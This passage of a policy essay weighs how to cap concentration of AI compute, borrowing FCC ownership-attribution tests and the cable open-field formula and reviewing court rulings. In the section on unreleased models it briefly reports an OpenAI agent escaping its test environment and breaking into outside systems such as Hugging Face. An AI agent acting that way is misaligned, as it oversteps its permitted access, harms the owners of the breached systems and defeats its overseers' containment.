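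Even a duopoly might not breach an ownership cap. Based on the revenue estimates, Anthropic would exceed a 30% cap but OpenAI would not, and neither would exceed a 50% cap.

### Models that only the developer or a few customers can use

The measures above are least useful for unreleased models, which may be the ones that matter most. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The agent was using two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The prototype had no customers, so its share of users, spending and revenue was zero.

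OpenAI also used its Astra model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes Astra experiments from late July. On 7 August the company restricted the model to research environments with higher security, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, guesses that staff gained access in late July, because researchers' use of AI rose sharply at that time.

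Sometimes a government decides who has access: public use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped during the export controls in June.

Sales to a few selected customers would also add little to a developer's share of industry revenue. If a developer licensed its best model to 40 banks for $1 million each, it would earn $40 million, or 0.02% of revenue in a $200 billion industry. The banks' advantage over their competitors could be worth far more than $40 million.

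A regulator could instead value a company's internal use of its models at the prices it charges customers. OpenAI has done this for its own researchers. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. These figures imply an average of at least $940 a day. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, their use would be worth at least $470 million over 250 working days. That is little more than 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue, so adding it to sales would hardly change the company's share. The regulator would therefore need to report internal use separately and compare it with other developers' internal use. It would also have to decide how to price a model that has never been on sale.

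OpenAI also measures how long its agents work. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Measuring time avoids the pricing problem but counts an hour from a weak agent the same as an hour from a strong one.

A third option is to measure how much compute each unreleased model uses. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the number of chips allocated to one kind of training and experiment with Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17%, offsetting most of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of this compute fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. A regulator that tracked only total compute would have missed the shift, because the total hardly changed.

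Compute doesn't show how capable a model is, so government testers would also need to compare each developer's best internal model with the best one on sale. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates models in partnership with leading developers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. A company that kept a model for its own staff might never have to submit it, depending on how the law defined deployment.

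These measures all depend on companies' own records. OpenAI published its figures voluntarily, calls them preliminary and says they cover most but not all use. It also argues that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track how far AI is automating their research. Chip-hours for each unreleased model would probably be the best starting point, because they can be counted without setting a price and a regulator could check them against the company's total compute. The rules would have to count closely related versions as one model, or a developer could make a large internal project look like several small ones.

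## Deciding whose share leases, investments and partnerships count towards

An attribution rule determines when a stake, loan, lease or contract makes an asset count towards a company's share of AI compute. For example, Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and the rule would determine whether the data centre counts towards SpaceX's share or Anthropic's. Without such a rule, a company near the cap could easily avoid it by putting its next data centre in a smaller firm's name, lending that firm the money and running the chips itself.

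### How the FCC attributes stations

The FCC counts a station towards a company's limit if the company has a "cognizable interest" in it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Media Ownership Rules*, these are interests that give their holder a realistic potential to affect a station's programming or other core operations. This is a much lower threshold than control. The national television cap covers every station in which a company has such an interest, as the FCC explained in July, so a small stake can add as many households to the company's total as outright ownership.

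Under the rules in the FCC's *Media Bureau Reinstates Commission's Prior Rule Changes Regarding Media Ownership* (2021), anyone with at least 5% of the voting stock of a company that holds a station's licence has a cognizable interest, meaning one that counts towards the ownership limits. The threshold is 20% for investment companies, insurers and bank trust departments, which usually invest passively, unless one of their representatives is an officer or director of the licence holder. Officers and directors have a cognizable interest whether or not they own stock.

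When an investor holds a stake through other companies, the FCC multiplies the percentages along the chain but leaves out any link above 50%, because a majority owner controls all of the next company's stake. In the agency's example, A owns 10% of X, X owns 60% of Y, and Y owns 25% of a licence holder. X's interest in the licence holder is 25% and A's is 2.5%, so the station counts towards X's limit but not A's.

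An investor could avoid the voting-stock test by using loans and non-voting shares. The FCC therefore also counts a station towards an investor's limit if the investor's shares and loans together exceed 33% of the licence holder's total equity and debt. This test applies only if the investor has an interest in another station in the same market or supplies more than 15% of the station's weekly programming. Investors who help a small business buy a station may exceed 33%, providing up to half of the business's finance, or lending up to 80% of the station's value if they hold no shares or options.

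Contracts can also make a station count towards a company's limit. If a company has an interest in one station and supplies the programmes for more than 15% of the airtime of another in the same market, both stations count, even though the other station's owner has to certify in writing that it keeps ultimate control of finances, staff and programming.

In radio, the FCC applies the same 15% threshold to agreements to sell another station's advertising. It adopted the test for television in its *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2014). A court threw the test out on procedural grounds, and the FCC readopted it in 2016 and repealed it in 2017. After an appeals court overturned the repeal, the FCC (2020) reinstated the test, but it dropped the test again in June 2021 because the Supreme Court had reversed the appeals court. One of the agency's reasons for the repeal was that joint sales agreements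 save money and help stations in smaller markets serve their communities. That is a good reason to allow such agreements, but it doesn't show that the company selling the advertising has no influence over the station.

The 2021 rules kept the tests for voting stock, for equity and debt, for supplying programmes, and for radio advertising. After the national cap's repeal takes effect in January 2027, these tests will matter mainly for limits on stations within one market. Those limits may soon weaken too. On 17 December the FCC will vote on whether to allow companies, case by case, to own more than two television stations in a market, according to TV Tech's *FCC Outlines 'More Flexible Approach' in Approving Broadcast Ownership Transactions*.

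### Owners on paper

A large station group can run a station without holding its licence. The Desk's *FCC says it granted ownership rule waivers to approve Nexstar-TEGNA deal* (2026) reports that Nexstar controlled more than 200 stations before it bought Tegna. Third parties own some of these stations on paper but let Nexstar run them. Broadcasters call stations run this way sidecars.

In March 2014 the FCC's Media Bureau said it would look closely at deals in which stations in the same market shared staff, facilities or advertising sales and also had a financial tie, such as a loan guarantee or an option to buy the station. The bureau withdrew this guidance in February 2017. Since 2018 television stations have had to publish their agreements to share services, with confidential parts removed, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the FCC declined to count stations on the basis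 of these agreements.

The 2014 guidance would be a useful model for AI. Many firms share a data centre, and many lenders guarantee loans, so neither is suspicious alone. But if a hyperscaler guarantees a new company's debt, leases all of the company's chips and holds an option to buy them, it has nearly everything an owner has except the title, and the chips should count towards its share.

### What a court required in 2001

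Drafters can't simply list every relationship that looks suspicious. The FCC used much the same tests for its cap on cable companies. In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), an opinion by Judge Williams, the federal appeals court in Washington examined those tests and rejected the cap itself.

The court upheld the 5% test. The FCC had relied on a survey showing that a 5% shareholder in a widely held company is usually one of its two or three largest, and the court thought it plausible that managers would listen to such an investor. The court also accepted the 33% test for equity and debt, although it found only modest support for the number. Companies and other parties had suggested figures from 10% to 50%, and the FCC had picked one near the middle that it had used before.

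Two other parts of the rules failed because the FCC had not given adequate reasons for them. The agency had abolished an exemption for minority shareholders in companies where another shareholder held a majority. It said a minority shareholder might still have influence, but made no finding that this happened. It had also decided that a limited partner, an investor who takes no part in running a partnership, would lose its exemption from attribution if it sold programmes to the partnership. Williams saw no connection between selling programmes and controlling which ones the partnership chose, because any bargaining power would come from the quality of the programmes, not from the partner's investment.

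Cloud companies that invest in AI developers also sell them compute. A regulator that treated those sales as a sign of influence would face the same objection, and would need evidence that the investment and the supply contract reinforce each other.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Google and Anthropic

Some of that evidence comes from merger investigations. Since late 2023, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that the authorities found nearly all of these deals to be outside merger law. Merger law generally covers deals that give one company control over another's decisions, and these deals gave the technology companies less control than that.

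Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy through its investment, its informal access to OpenAI's governance, its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and its role as exclusive supplier of compute. But the authority concluded that Microsoft did not have control. OpenAI had found other investors, and Microsoft had exchanged exclusive supply for a right of first refusal, which gave it the first chance to provide new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025. It disclosed that it would hold about 27% of OpenAI, counting securities that can convert into shares. That percentage falls if OpenAI issues new shares to others.

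Vaithyanathan argues that OpenAI never became independent of Microsoft, and that companies can design deals to fall just short of control. The second claim is convincing, but the first is less so because OpenAI can now choose its suppliers freely, which it could not do before these negotiations. Microsoft's remaining tie to OpenAI is mostly a financial stake, and a regulator would need to show that a 27% shareholder without exclusive supply still has influence.

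In a January 2025 report, Federal Trade Commission staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, as well as varying degrees of consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. The spending commitments are the kind of link between investment and supply that the FCC failed to show in 2001.

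Google's investment in Anthropic shows how little compute the FCC's tests might attribute to an investor. In March 2025, the New York Times reported from court filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. Its agreement capped its stake at 15%, and it had no votes, board seats or board observers. On those terms, the 5% voting-stock test would not apply to Google, and its 14% stake is well below the 33% threshold for equity and debt. None of Anthropic's compute would count towards Google's share, although Google was one of Anthropic's main suppliers, investors and competitors.

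The result changes if a law counts non-voting shares. Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic used about 6% of all the compute sold by then. A 5% ownership test that counted any kind of share would add Anthropic's compute to Google's, putting Google between 25% and 31%. The figure would be 31% if Anthropic rented no chips from Google, and 25% if it rented all of them from Google, because the regulator would already have counted those chips. By the same method, Microsoft, which owned 17% and has a stake in OpenAI, would be between 17% and 26%. To narrow these ranges, a regulator would need to know which chips each developer rents from whom.

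One solution would be to set a lower equity threshold for investors that are also suppliers. For example, a law could count a developer's compute towards the share of any company that owns at least 10% of the developer's stock, voting or not, and provides more than 15% of the developer's compute. The FCC's equity-and-debt test already combines finance and supply like this, but its threshold is too high to cover most of these partnerships.

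Vaithyanathan acknowledges that extending merger law to cover influence would also catch ordinary investments. Counting a developer's compute towards its investors' shares under a cap would interfere less with those investments. A pension fund that owns no chips could hold 14% of a developer with 10% of all compute, and the fund's share would be only 10%. The rule would restrict companies that already have a lot of compute.

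### One cluster, three companies

Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents. Company A owns 2.5 million. It uses 1.5 million itself and leases a single cluster of the other million to developer B for five years. B owns no chips and uses only the leased cluster. Company C owns and uses 1.2 million chips and holds 14% of B's voting shares. Other companies own and use the remaining 6.3 million.

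The cluster counts towards A's share under an ownership test, B's under a use test, and C's under an investment test with a 5% threshold. A law could also apply all three tests, so that the cluster counts towards the share of every company that meets any of them.

| Company | Ownership test | Use test | Investment test | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| B | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
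| C | 12% | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| Others | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 120% |

With a 20% cap, A is over the limit if the law counts ownership, C is over it if the law counts investment, and nobody is over it if the law counts use. If the law applies all three tests, both A and C are over.

The shares in the last column add up to 120% because the cluster, which is 10% of the country's compute, counts three times. If four more companies each held 14% of B, the cluster would count seven times and the total would be 160%. A cap is meant to limit each company's influence separately, and several companies can influence the same chips, so the total can exceed 100%. But the regulator must still divide by the 10 million chips that exist. If it divided by the 12 million it had attributed, C's share would fall from 22% to about 18%, which is under the cap. Shares that add up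 to more than 100% are also unsuitable for calculating an HHI, which assumes a total of 100%.

The regulator could avoid double counting by splitting the cluster in proportion to ownership of B. C would then be assigned 14% of it, or 140,000 chips, and its share would be 13.4%. That would be a fair way to divide profits, but C's influence over B also depends on how the other shares are held. With 14% of the votes, C might be B's largest shareholder, or it might be powerless because another investor holds 51%.

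Whether C's stake in B counts also depends on the kind of investment. If C's shares carried no votes, the FCC's voting-stock test would not apply. Suppose B has $60 billion of equity and $40 billion of debt. C's 14% of the equity is worth $8.4 billion, so C would exceed 33% of the combined total only if it had also lent B more than $24.6 billion. C would meet the FCC's other condition because it has compute in the same market.

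Another company, D, might own part of C. If D held 30% of C, the FCC's method would attribute to it 30% of C's 14% stake in B, or 4.2% of B, and the cluster would not count towards D's share. If D held 60% of C, the full 14% would be attributed to it and the cluster would count.

The length of the lease matters most for A's share. A rule like the one in Texas for capacity sold for at least four years would bring that share down to 15%, provided A had no stake in B. If A could cancel the lease at a month's notice, it could threaten to take away all of B's compute, so the cluster should still count towards A's share. A would have similar power near the end of a five-year lease, when B has to negotiate a renewal. The law could therefore exclude the chips from A's share for the first four years and include them again in the fifth.

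### Who can reallocate the chips

Another test is which company can switch the chips from one job to another without anyone else's permission. This measures the ability to direct compute more closely than ownership or payment does. OpenAI evidently controls what its rented chips do, since it moved many of them to other models within a week of restricting Astra.

Amazon reportedly built its Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. If so, the campus would be about 40% of Anthropic's compute, but an ownership test would count all of the campus towards Amazon's share.

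Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on about 435,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's high estimate. OpenAI may be unable to move these chips to research, while Microsoft can decide how many to provide and what to do with them when demand falls. A cap on compute should therefore count them towards Microsoft's share. If the cap instead limits influence over what people read and believe, the use should count towards OpenAI's share, because OpenAI trained the model that writes the answers.

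Anthropic's arrangements are harder to classify. It pays for the compute that cloud companies use to run its models for their customers, roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, but it may not be able to move those chips to its own research. A rule based on who pays would assign them to Anthropic, while a rule based on who can reassign the chips might assign them to Amazon or Google. The regulator would have to read the contracts, and companies near the cap would have a reason to rewrite them. A cloud company could give a developer a formal right to redirect the chips but charge a penalty for using it. The regulator should also check the operating records to see who has moved chips between jobs.

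A supplier may be able to refuse supply even if it can't reallocate chips it has already leased. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so its suppliers can't easily take chips back mid-contract. They can still decline to renew a contract or to provide the next generation of chips. A law meant to protect developers from such refusals should count leased chips towards the owner's share as well as the developer's, even if the shares then add up to more than 100%.

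## Setting the percentage

Congress settled on 39% for television as a political compromise. For cable companies, the FCC tried to calculate a limit, starting from what an independent channel needs to survive. A federal appeals court rejected the result twice, but regulators could use the same method to set a cap on AI compute.

### The open-field formula

In 1992 Congress told the FCC to limit the number of subscribers one cable company could serve, so that no company could unfairly keep programmes from reaching viewers. If a large enough company refuses to carry a channel that has no cables or satellites of its own, the rest of the market may be too small to support it. The open field is the part of the market that must stay outside that company's control for the channel to survive.

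Suppose a channel needs to reach a fraction v of all the country's subscribers to survive. It reaches only a fraction p of the customers of companies that carry it, because some of them put it in a package that many customers don't buy. If a company with a share s of all subscribers refuses the channel, the channel can still reach p × (1 − s) of all subscribers. That must be at least v, so the open field, 1 − s, must be at least v/p. The highest cap that protects the channel is therefore 1 − v/p.

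### The 1999 calculation

The FCC first set the limit in 1993, at 30% of the homes that cable systems could serve. In 1999 it switched to counting actual subscribers, including satellite customers. The FCC's *Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act of 1992* (1999) explains that the change loosened the limit, because 30% of all these subscribers equalled 36.7% of cable subscribers.

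The FCC decided that the average channel needed 15 million subscribers, or 18.56% of the national total of roughly 80 million, which it rounded up to 20%. It also estimated that a channel reaches about half the subscribers of the companies that carry it, so a channel would need an "open field" of companies serving 40% of subscribers. Capping a single company at 60% would leave that much open. But the FCC wanted channels to survive even if the two largest companies both refused to carry them, so it limited each to 30%.

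Judge Williams accepted in 2001 that the FCC could stop any single company from putting a channel out of business. But to justify a limit of 30% instead of 60%, the agency needed either evidence that two companies might conspire to refuse a channel or legal authority to protect channels from two companies that refused independently, and it had neither. Its only argument about collusion was that collusion becomes less likely as the number of firms grows, which is true of any market and so doesn't help to choose between limits. The law covered only unfair obstruction, and Williams saw nothing unfair in two companies independently deciding that a channel wasn't worth carrying.

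Williams concluded that the evidence supported a cap of 60% and nothing lower, without deciding whether the 40% open field was correct. The court also sent back an FCC rule that a cable company could fill no more than 40% of its channels with programming from its own affiliates. He wrote that an agency couldn't be expected to show why 40% was materially better than 39% or 41%, but that it had to connect its number to the facts.

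### The 2008 calculation

The FCC then tried to find out how many subscribers a channel needs. AT&T, at the time a large cable company, listed nearly 50 channels with fewer than 15 million subscribers, including some that had lasted more than five years with under 3 million. The FCC pointed out that several of these channels had since grown quickly. Oxygen, for instance, went from 14.7 million subscribers in 2001 to 49 million in early 2004. Channels said they needed 40 to 60 million, but they gave those figures while opposing a proposal to sell channels to viewers one at a time, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The FCC also surveyed channels about when they had become profitable, but most of the replies were incomplete.

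The FCC eventually relied on a study by one of its researchers, Brown (2004), who analysed which channels had survived between 1984 and 2001. A channel growing at the average rate needed about 19 million subscribers after five years to have a 70% chance of surviving that long, and 41.5 million after ten years to have the same chance of surviving ten. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Releases Research Study Regarding Correlation of Distribution to Survival of Cable* (2004), a law firm's summary, notes that the study covered only launches and closures and did not examine the channels' finances.

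The FCC used the five-year figure. In its new rule, it no longer assumed that two companies would refuse a channel, but it again set the cap at 30% (*The Commission's Cable Horizontal and Vertical Ownership Limits*, 2008).

| | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a channel needs | 15 million | 19.03 million |
| All subscribers | About 80 million | About 96 million |
| Share needed (v) | 18.56%, rounded up to 20% | 19.8% |
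| Share reached where carried (p) | 50% | 27.42% |
| Open field (v/p) | 40% | 72% |
| Companies that refuse | Two | One |
| Resulting cap | 30% | 28%, rounded up to 30% |

The share a channel needed had hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference came from the lower p. With the old p of 50%, the 2008 figures would have given a cap of 60%. The FCC said p was lower because cable companies were placing most new channels in digital packages with fewer subscribers.

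The choice of five years mattered just as much. The ten-year figure was 41.5 million, or 43% of all subscribers. A channel with a p of 27.42% would reach only 26 million people even if every company in the country carried it, so no cap could have protected it under the ten-year figure.

Next TV's *FCC Releases 30% Cable-Subscriber Cap Order* reports that the FCC raised its calculated cap from 28% to 30% "for consistency" with the existing limit and thought the change was unlikely to do any harm. But by the FCC's own figures, if a company with 30% of subscribers refused to carry a channel, the channel would reach about 18.4 million people, roughly 600,000 fewer than it needed.

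### Why the court rejected the cap again

Comcast, which had about 27% of subscribers, challenged the new rule and won in the D.C. Circuit's *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009). The court objected mainly that the FCC had not properly accounted for competition from satellite television, although the 2001 ruling required it to.

Competition matters because a company can lose market share when it refuses a channel. Suppose a cable company with 40% of subscribers refuses a popular channel, and a tenth of its customers switch to satellite to get it. The part of the market open to the channel grows from 60% to 64%. A company that expects this loss is also less likely to refuse the channel.

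The FCC had counted satellite customers in total subscribers, but not in its other two inputs. Its estimate of what a channel needs used data that ended in 2001, and satellite companies' share had since risen from 18% to 33%. Its estimate of p left out satellite subscribers altogether. The agency argued that switching was costly and that satellite companies didn't offer telephone or internet service. The court replied that almost half of satellite customers had previously had cable, and that satellite companies were selling bundles with telephone companies. The FCC also said the effect of competition would be hard to model. The court thought this might justify simplifying assumptions, but not ignoring the effect.

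The FCC's case looked worse because the agency had arrived at 30% again. The court observed that the FCC had changed its formula twice since 1993 while the limit stayed the same. On the 2001 evidence, a single company could safely have had 60% of the market. By 2008 there were more channels and much more competition, yet the FCC set the limit at half that figure. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Robert M. McDowell* had predicted the defeat. McDowell asked how a number that had failed in 2001 could succeed when satellite was roughly twice as large a competitor.

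The FCC had openly adjusted its result to match the old 30% limit, which made it hard to believe that the formula had determined the number, though the move to digital packages was real and the match could have been a coincidence. The concern behind the cap was also real. In *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein*, Adelstein defended the cap by saying that small independent producers kept telling him they couldn't get onto cable systems, and that the four largest distributors still had 63% of subscribers. But the court doubted that a third attempt would succeed, and struck down the cap instead of leaving it in force while the agency tried again.

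A regulator setting a cap on compute could avoid this problem by publishing its formula and data sources before it calculates the result. It should also let the cap change when the inputs do.

### Adapting the formula to compute

In the version for AI, v is the share of all AI compute that a new frontier developer needs, and p is the share it could obtain of the compute that the refusing company doesn't own. The highest cap that protects the developer is again 1 − v/p. The inputs in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

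| Share needed (v) | Share obtainable (p) | Open field | Highest cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 3% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 3% | 5% | 60% | 40% |
| 3% | 4% | 75% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 100% | None suffices |

Suppose the developer needs 3% of all compute (v) and can get 10% of whatever compute is available to it (p). If a company with 70% of all compute refused to supply it, the developer could still get a tenth of the remaining 30%, which is exactly the 3% it needs. If v and p are both 5%, the developer needs all the compute it could get from the entire market, so a refusal by a company of any size would leave it short.

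Small errors in p matter most when p is close to v. If v is 3%, a fall in p from 10% to 9% lowers the cap by about three points, but a fall from 5% to 4% lowers it by 15 points. Google has about 25% of world compute, so it would have to shrink only if the open field were larger than 75%.

It is also harder to estimate p for compute than for cable. A household can receive many channels at once, but a chip that one developer has rented isn't available to anyone else, so how much a newcomer can obtain depends on how much its rivals have already reserved. If a government wanted room for three newcomers that each needed 3%, it would have to set v at 9% and estimate how much all three could obtain together.

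The formula can also cover refusals by several companies. If v is 3% and p is 10%, the 70% can be divided between two companies at 35% each or among five at 14% each. Google and Microsoft would both have exceeded a 14% limit at the end of 2025. The 2001 ruling depended on the wording of the cable law, and a new law could expressly protect developers from independent refusals by several companies. Lawmakers would have a better reason to do this in AI than the FCC had in cable, because several of the largest cloud companies sell their own models and might each prefer not to supply a new competitor. But a regulator would still need evidence that these companies had refused or were likely to.

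### How much compute does a new developer need?

The best available evidence on v is how much compute existing developers used when they were smaller. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents and xAI, founded the year before, had about 203,000. Companies worldwide had bought roughly 7 million by then, so each developer had about 3% of the total. These two had the least compute of the five large American developers that Epoch AI tracks, and both were able to keep competing.

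This shows that 3% was enough, but not that it was necessary. A single training run takes far less. In 2024 xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 rented H100s, or 0.3% of the compute sold by the end of that year. But a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

The example of Chinese developers suggests a lower figure. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's* (2026) covers only American companies so far, but cites the leading Chinese laboratories as an example of developers that compete globally with fewer resources. If five laboratories shared equally the 5% or so of world compute that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners, each would have about 1%. Their actual share would be lower because other Chinese companies use some of those chips, or higher if the laboratories rent many chips abroad or use smuggled ones.

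The answer also depends on what counts as survival. You and Bye note that every developer specialising in AI models, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, had annualized revenue below $1 billion in late 2025. For a developer to keep releasing good models with investors' money, 1% may be enough, but it probably needs several times as much to compete with the leaders for customers. Brown could compare channels that survived with channels that closed, but there have been too few frontier developers for a similar study to be very informative.

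The share of compute a developer needs also changes quickly. OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's, so a developer that had to keep pace with OpenAI would need a share that rose by about a third each year, from 3% to 4%, then 5.3% and 7.1%. With p fixed at 10%, the cap would fall from 70% to 60%, then 47% and 29%. If a developer instead needed a fixed amount of compute, its required share would fall each year. An amount equal to 3% of the world total at the end of 2024 was 1% a year later. A legislature would have to decide whether to protect developers at the frontier or those a few years behind it, and the two aims would soon require very different caps.

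### How much could it obtain?

There is no direct measure of p, because nobody records how many chips a developer could have rented but didn't. The compute developers did obtain gives a rough idea of p.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented 1.74 million H100-equivalents, about 12% of all the compute that Google didn't own. If a newcomer that Google had refused could rent the same share, p would be at least 12%, and with v at 3% the cap would be 75%. But a newcomer would probably rent less, because OpenAI had about a billion users and could sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars.

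The start-up Reflection AI is a more realistic comparison. It rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for what Epoch AI estimates to be 280,000 H100-equivalents. If Reflection pays the same price per chip, it gets about 46,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of the compute that Google didn't own at the end of 2025. With p that low, no cap would get the start-up to 1%, let alone 3%.

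Reflection may not have wanted more compute, or it may have lacked the money to buy it. A cap can stop one company from withholding supply, but it doesn't give newcomers the money to buy compute. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, 3% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $10.5 billion a year. At about $4.50 an hour, the rate implied by Google's contract with SpaceX, it would cost nearly $24 billion.

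Supply has also been tight. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, and suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were responsible. Long contracts, often for five years, leave even less for newcomers. A shortage lowers p, which lowers the cap. If p fell from 10% to 5% while v stayed at 3%, the cap would drop from 70% to 40%, and a company with half of all compute would have to sell some of it even though it had neither grown nor refused anyone. A regulator could avoid this by averaging p over several years, but the average would soon be out of date in an industry that triples in size every year.

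The current evidence therefore doesn't support any particular percentage. Reasonable inputs give results ranging from a cap of about 90%, for a well-funded developer that needs only 1%, to no adequate cap at all. A regulator could narrow the range by requiring cloud companies to report how much capacity they have free, when their contracts expire and which developer requests they turn down.

### New data centres

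A developer that is refused compute can sometimes build its own data centre, whereas a channel refused by a cable operator couldn't easily build its own cable network. xAI, founded in 2023, had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running near Memphis by September 2024. The world's stock of compute also roughly tripled in 2025, so most chips are very new. A company that holds a large share of existing chips can't withhold chips that Nvidia hasn't made yet.

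After the Comcast ruling, an American court would probably expect a regulator to take this into account. The regulator could do so by calculating v and p from the capacity that will become available over the next two years, including chips that a newcomer could buy for itself. This would usually raise p and therefore the cap. It would also show when the bottleneck was the supply of chips or electricity, which a cap on data-centre owners would do little to relieve.

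### Harms the formula doesn't measure

The open-field formula tests only whether a newcomer could survive a refusal, but a large supplier can also do harm by demanding better terms. In 1992 Congress was also concerned that cable companies could make channels give them ownership stakes or exclusive contracts, and Williams thought a company might manage this with somewhat less than 60% of the market. The FCC considered basing its 2008 limit on a theory of bargaining between cable companies and channels. It found that the theory helped show a limit was needed, but it didn't have enough evidence to derive a number. Since cloud companies already hold stakes in the developers they supply, bargaining power may be a bigger problem in AI than refusal. A cap based on bargaining power would probably be lower than the formula's, though the regulator would again need evidence for the number.

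The formula also doesn't give the share of compute at which a company would become politically or militarily dangerous. Under a 70% cap, one company could own more than twice as much compute as everyone else combined, even if several small developers were doing well. A 50% cap would at least prevent any company from owning more than all the others combined, but that would offer little protection if the others were scattered among many countries and couldn't act together.

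A company's lead over its nearest rival may matter more than its share of the total. A company with 30% of all compute has no lead if a rival also has 30%, but it has at least ten times as much as any rival if none has more than 3%. To find a dangerous level, researchers would have to estimate how much more capable a company's models become with a given lead in compute, and what the company could do with them before others caught up or a government intervened. Neither the FCC's method nor Epoch AI's estimates of compute shares address those questions.

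The formula is most useful as an upper limit. A cap above 1 − v/p would not protect newcomers from even a single refusal, so a legislature that wants to protect them has no reason to go higher. If it wants a lower cap because it fears concentrated power, it will have to defend the number as a political judgement.

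## Finding legal authority that survives in court

In 1992 Congress expressly told the FCC to limit the size of cable companies, and the companies still fought the limit in court until they won in 2009. A cap on AI compute or model access would have a weaker legal basis, because no American law tells any agency to set one.

### Why the United States would need a new statute

Antitrust law applies to mergers and unlawful conduct but not to size alone. European competition law has much the same limitation. Caffarra (2024) explains in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* that European enforcers must show first that a firm has significant market power and then that its conduct illegally impedes competition.

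The Federal Trade Commission's founding statute forbids "unfair methods of competition", and the agency could try to write a cap as a rule against them. But in August 2024 a federal court in Texas threw out the agency's ban on non-compete clauses in employment contracts, holding that Congress had not given it the power to make such binding rules. The agency dropped its appeal in 2025. The Commerce Department can restrict chip exports, but not how many chips an American company keeps at home. The FCC's television cap depended on its power to license stations, but running a data centre requires no federal licence.

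Supreme Court precedent would also count against an agency that stretched an old law to cover AI. Since 2022 the Court has expressly demanded clear authorisation from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance, and since 2024 courts have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Even the cable statute didn't clearly authorise everything the FCC wanted to do under it. Williams wrote in 2001 that when an agency's reading of a law tests the limits of Congress's power, the court expects a clear sign that Congress intended it.

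### The free-speech test for cable caps

The cable companies' main constitutional argument was that a cap violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. The Supreme Court treats a cable company's choice of channels as speech, much like a newspaper editor's choice of articles. A limit on subscribers therefore restricts how many people the company can speak to.

American courts review most economic regulation leniently, asking only whether the legislature had a rational basis for it. They are very strict with laws that target speech because of its content, and few such laws survive. They reviewed the cable cap under intermediate scrutiny, a test between these two. The government must show that its rule advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

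A district court held the cable provision unconstitutional in 1993, and the FCC suspended the cap. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling. It held that Congress could set a limit because the provision did not depend on the content of speech and Congress had good evidence that concentration threatened both competition and the diversity of ideas.

The following year the same court sent back the FCC's 30% limit. Williams wrote that the power to impose some limit is not the power to impose "any limit imaginable". The FCC had to show that the harm was real and not conjectural. It could rely on predictions and didn't need a complete factual record, but it had no evidence of the collusion it had assumed in setting the limit.

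The D.C. Circuit struck down the cap in 2009 under ordinary administrative law, which requires an agency to examine the relevant data and explain its decision satisfactorily. The court did not decide the First Amendment question. A number chosen by an agency must satisfy both administrative law and the Constitution. If Congress writes the number into a statute, only the constitutional test applies.

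Parts of the 2001 decision would help defenders of an AI cap. Williams accepted that the government may ensure that a channel has at least two routes to the viewers it needs, even if no company has behaved anticompetitively. Congress could similarly try to ensure that a frontier developer always has a second adequate supplier of compute, without proving that any cloud company had refused to supply one. That would justify only a high cap, though, because the aim is to protect developers against a refusal by one supplier at a time.

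The FCC had also reduced the burden on speech by not counting some customers toward a company's share. These were customers the company won by laying cable in competition with an existing operator, and customers in systems franchised after the rule was adopted. The cap therefore mainly restricted growth by acquisition. A similar exemption for new data centres would make an AI cap easier to defend in court, but it would also exempt most of the growth the cap was supposed to limit, because the largest owners of AI chips have grown mainly by building data centres.

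### Owning chips

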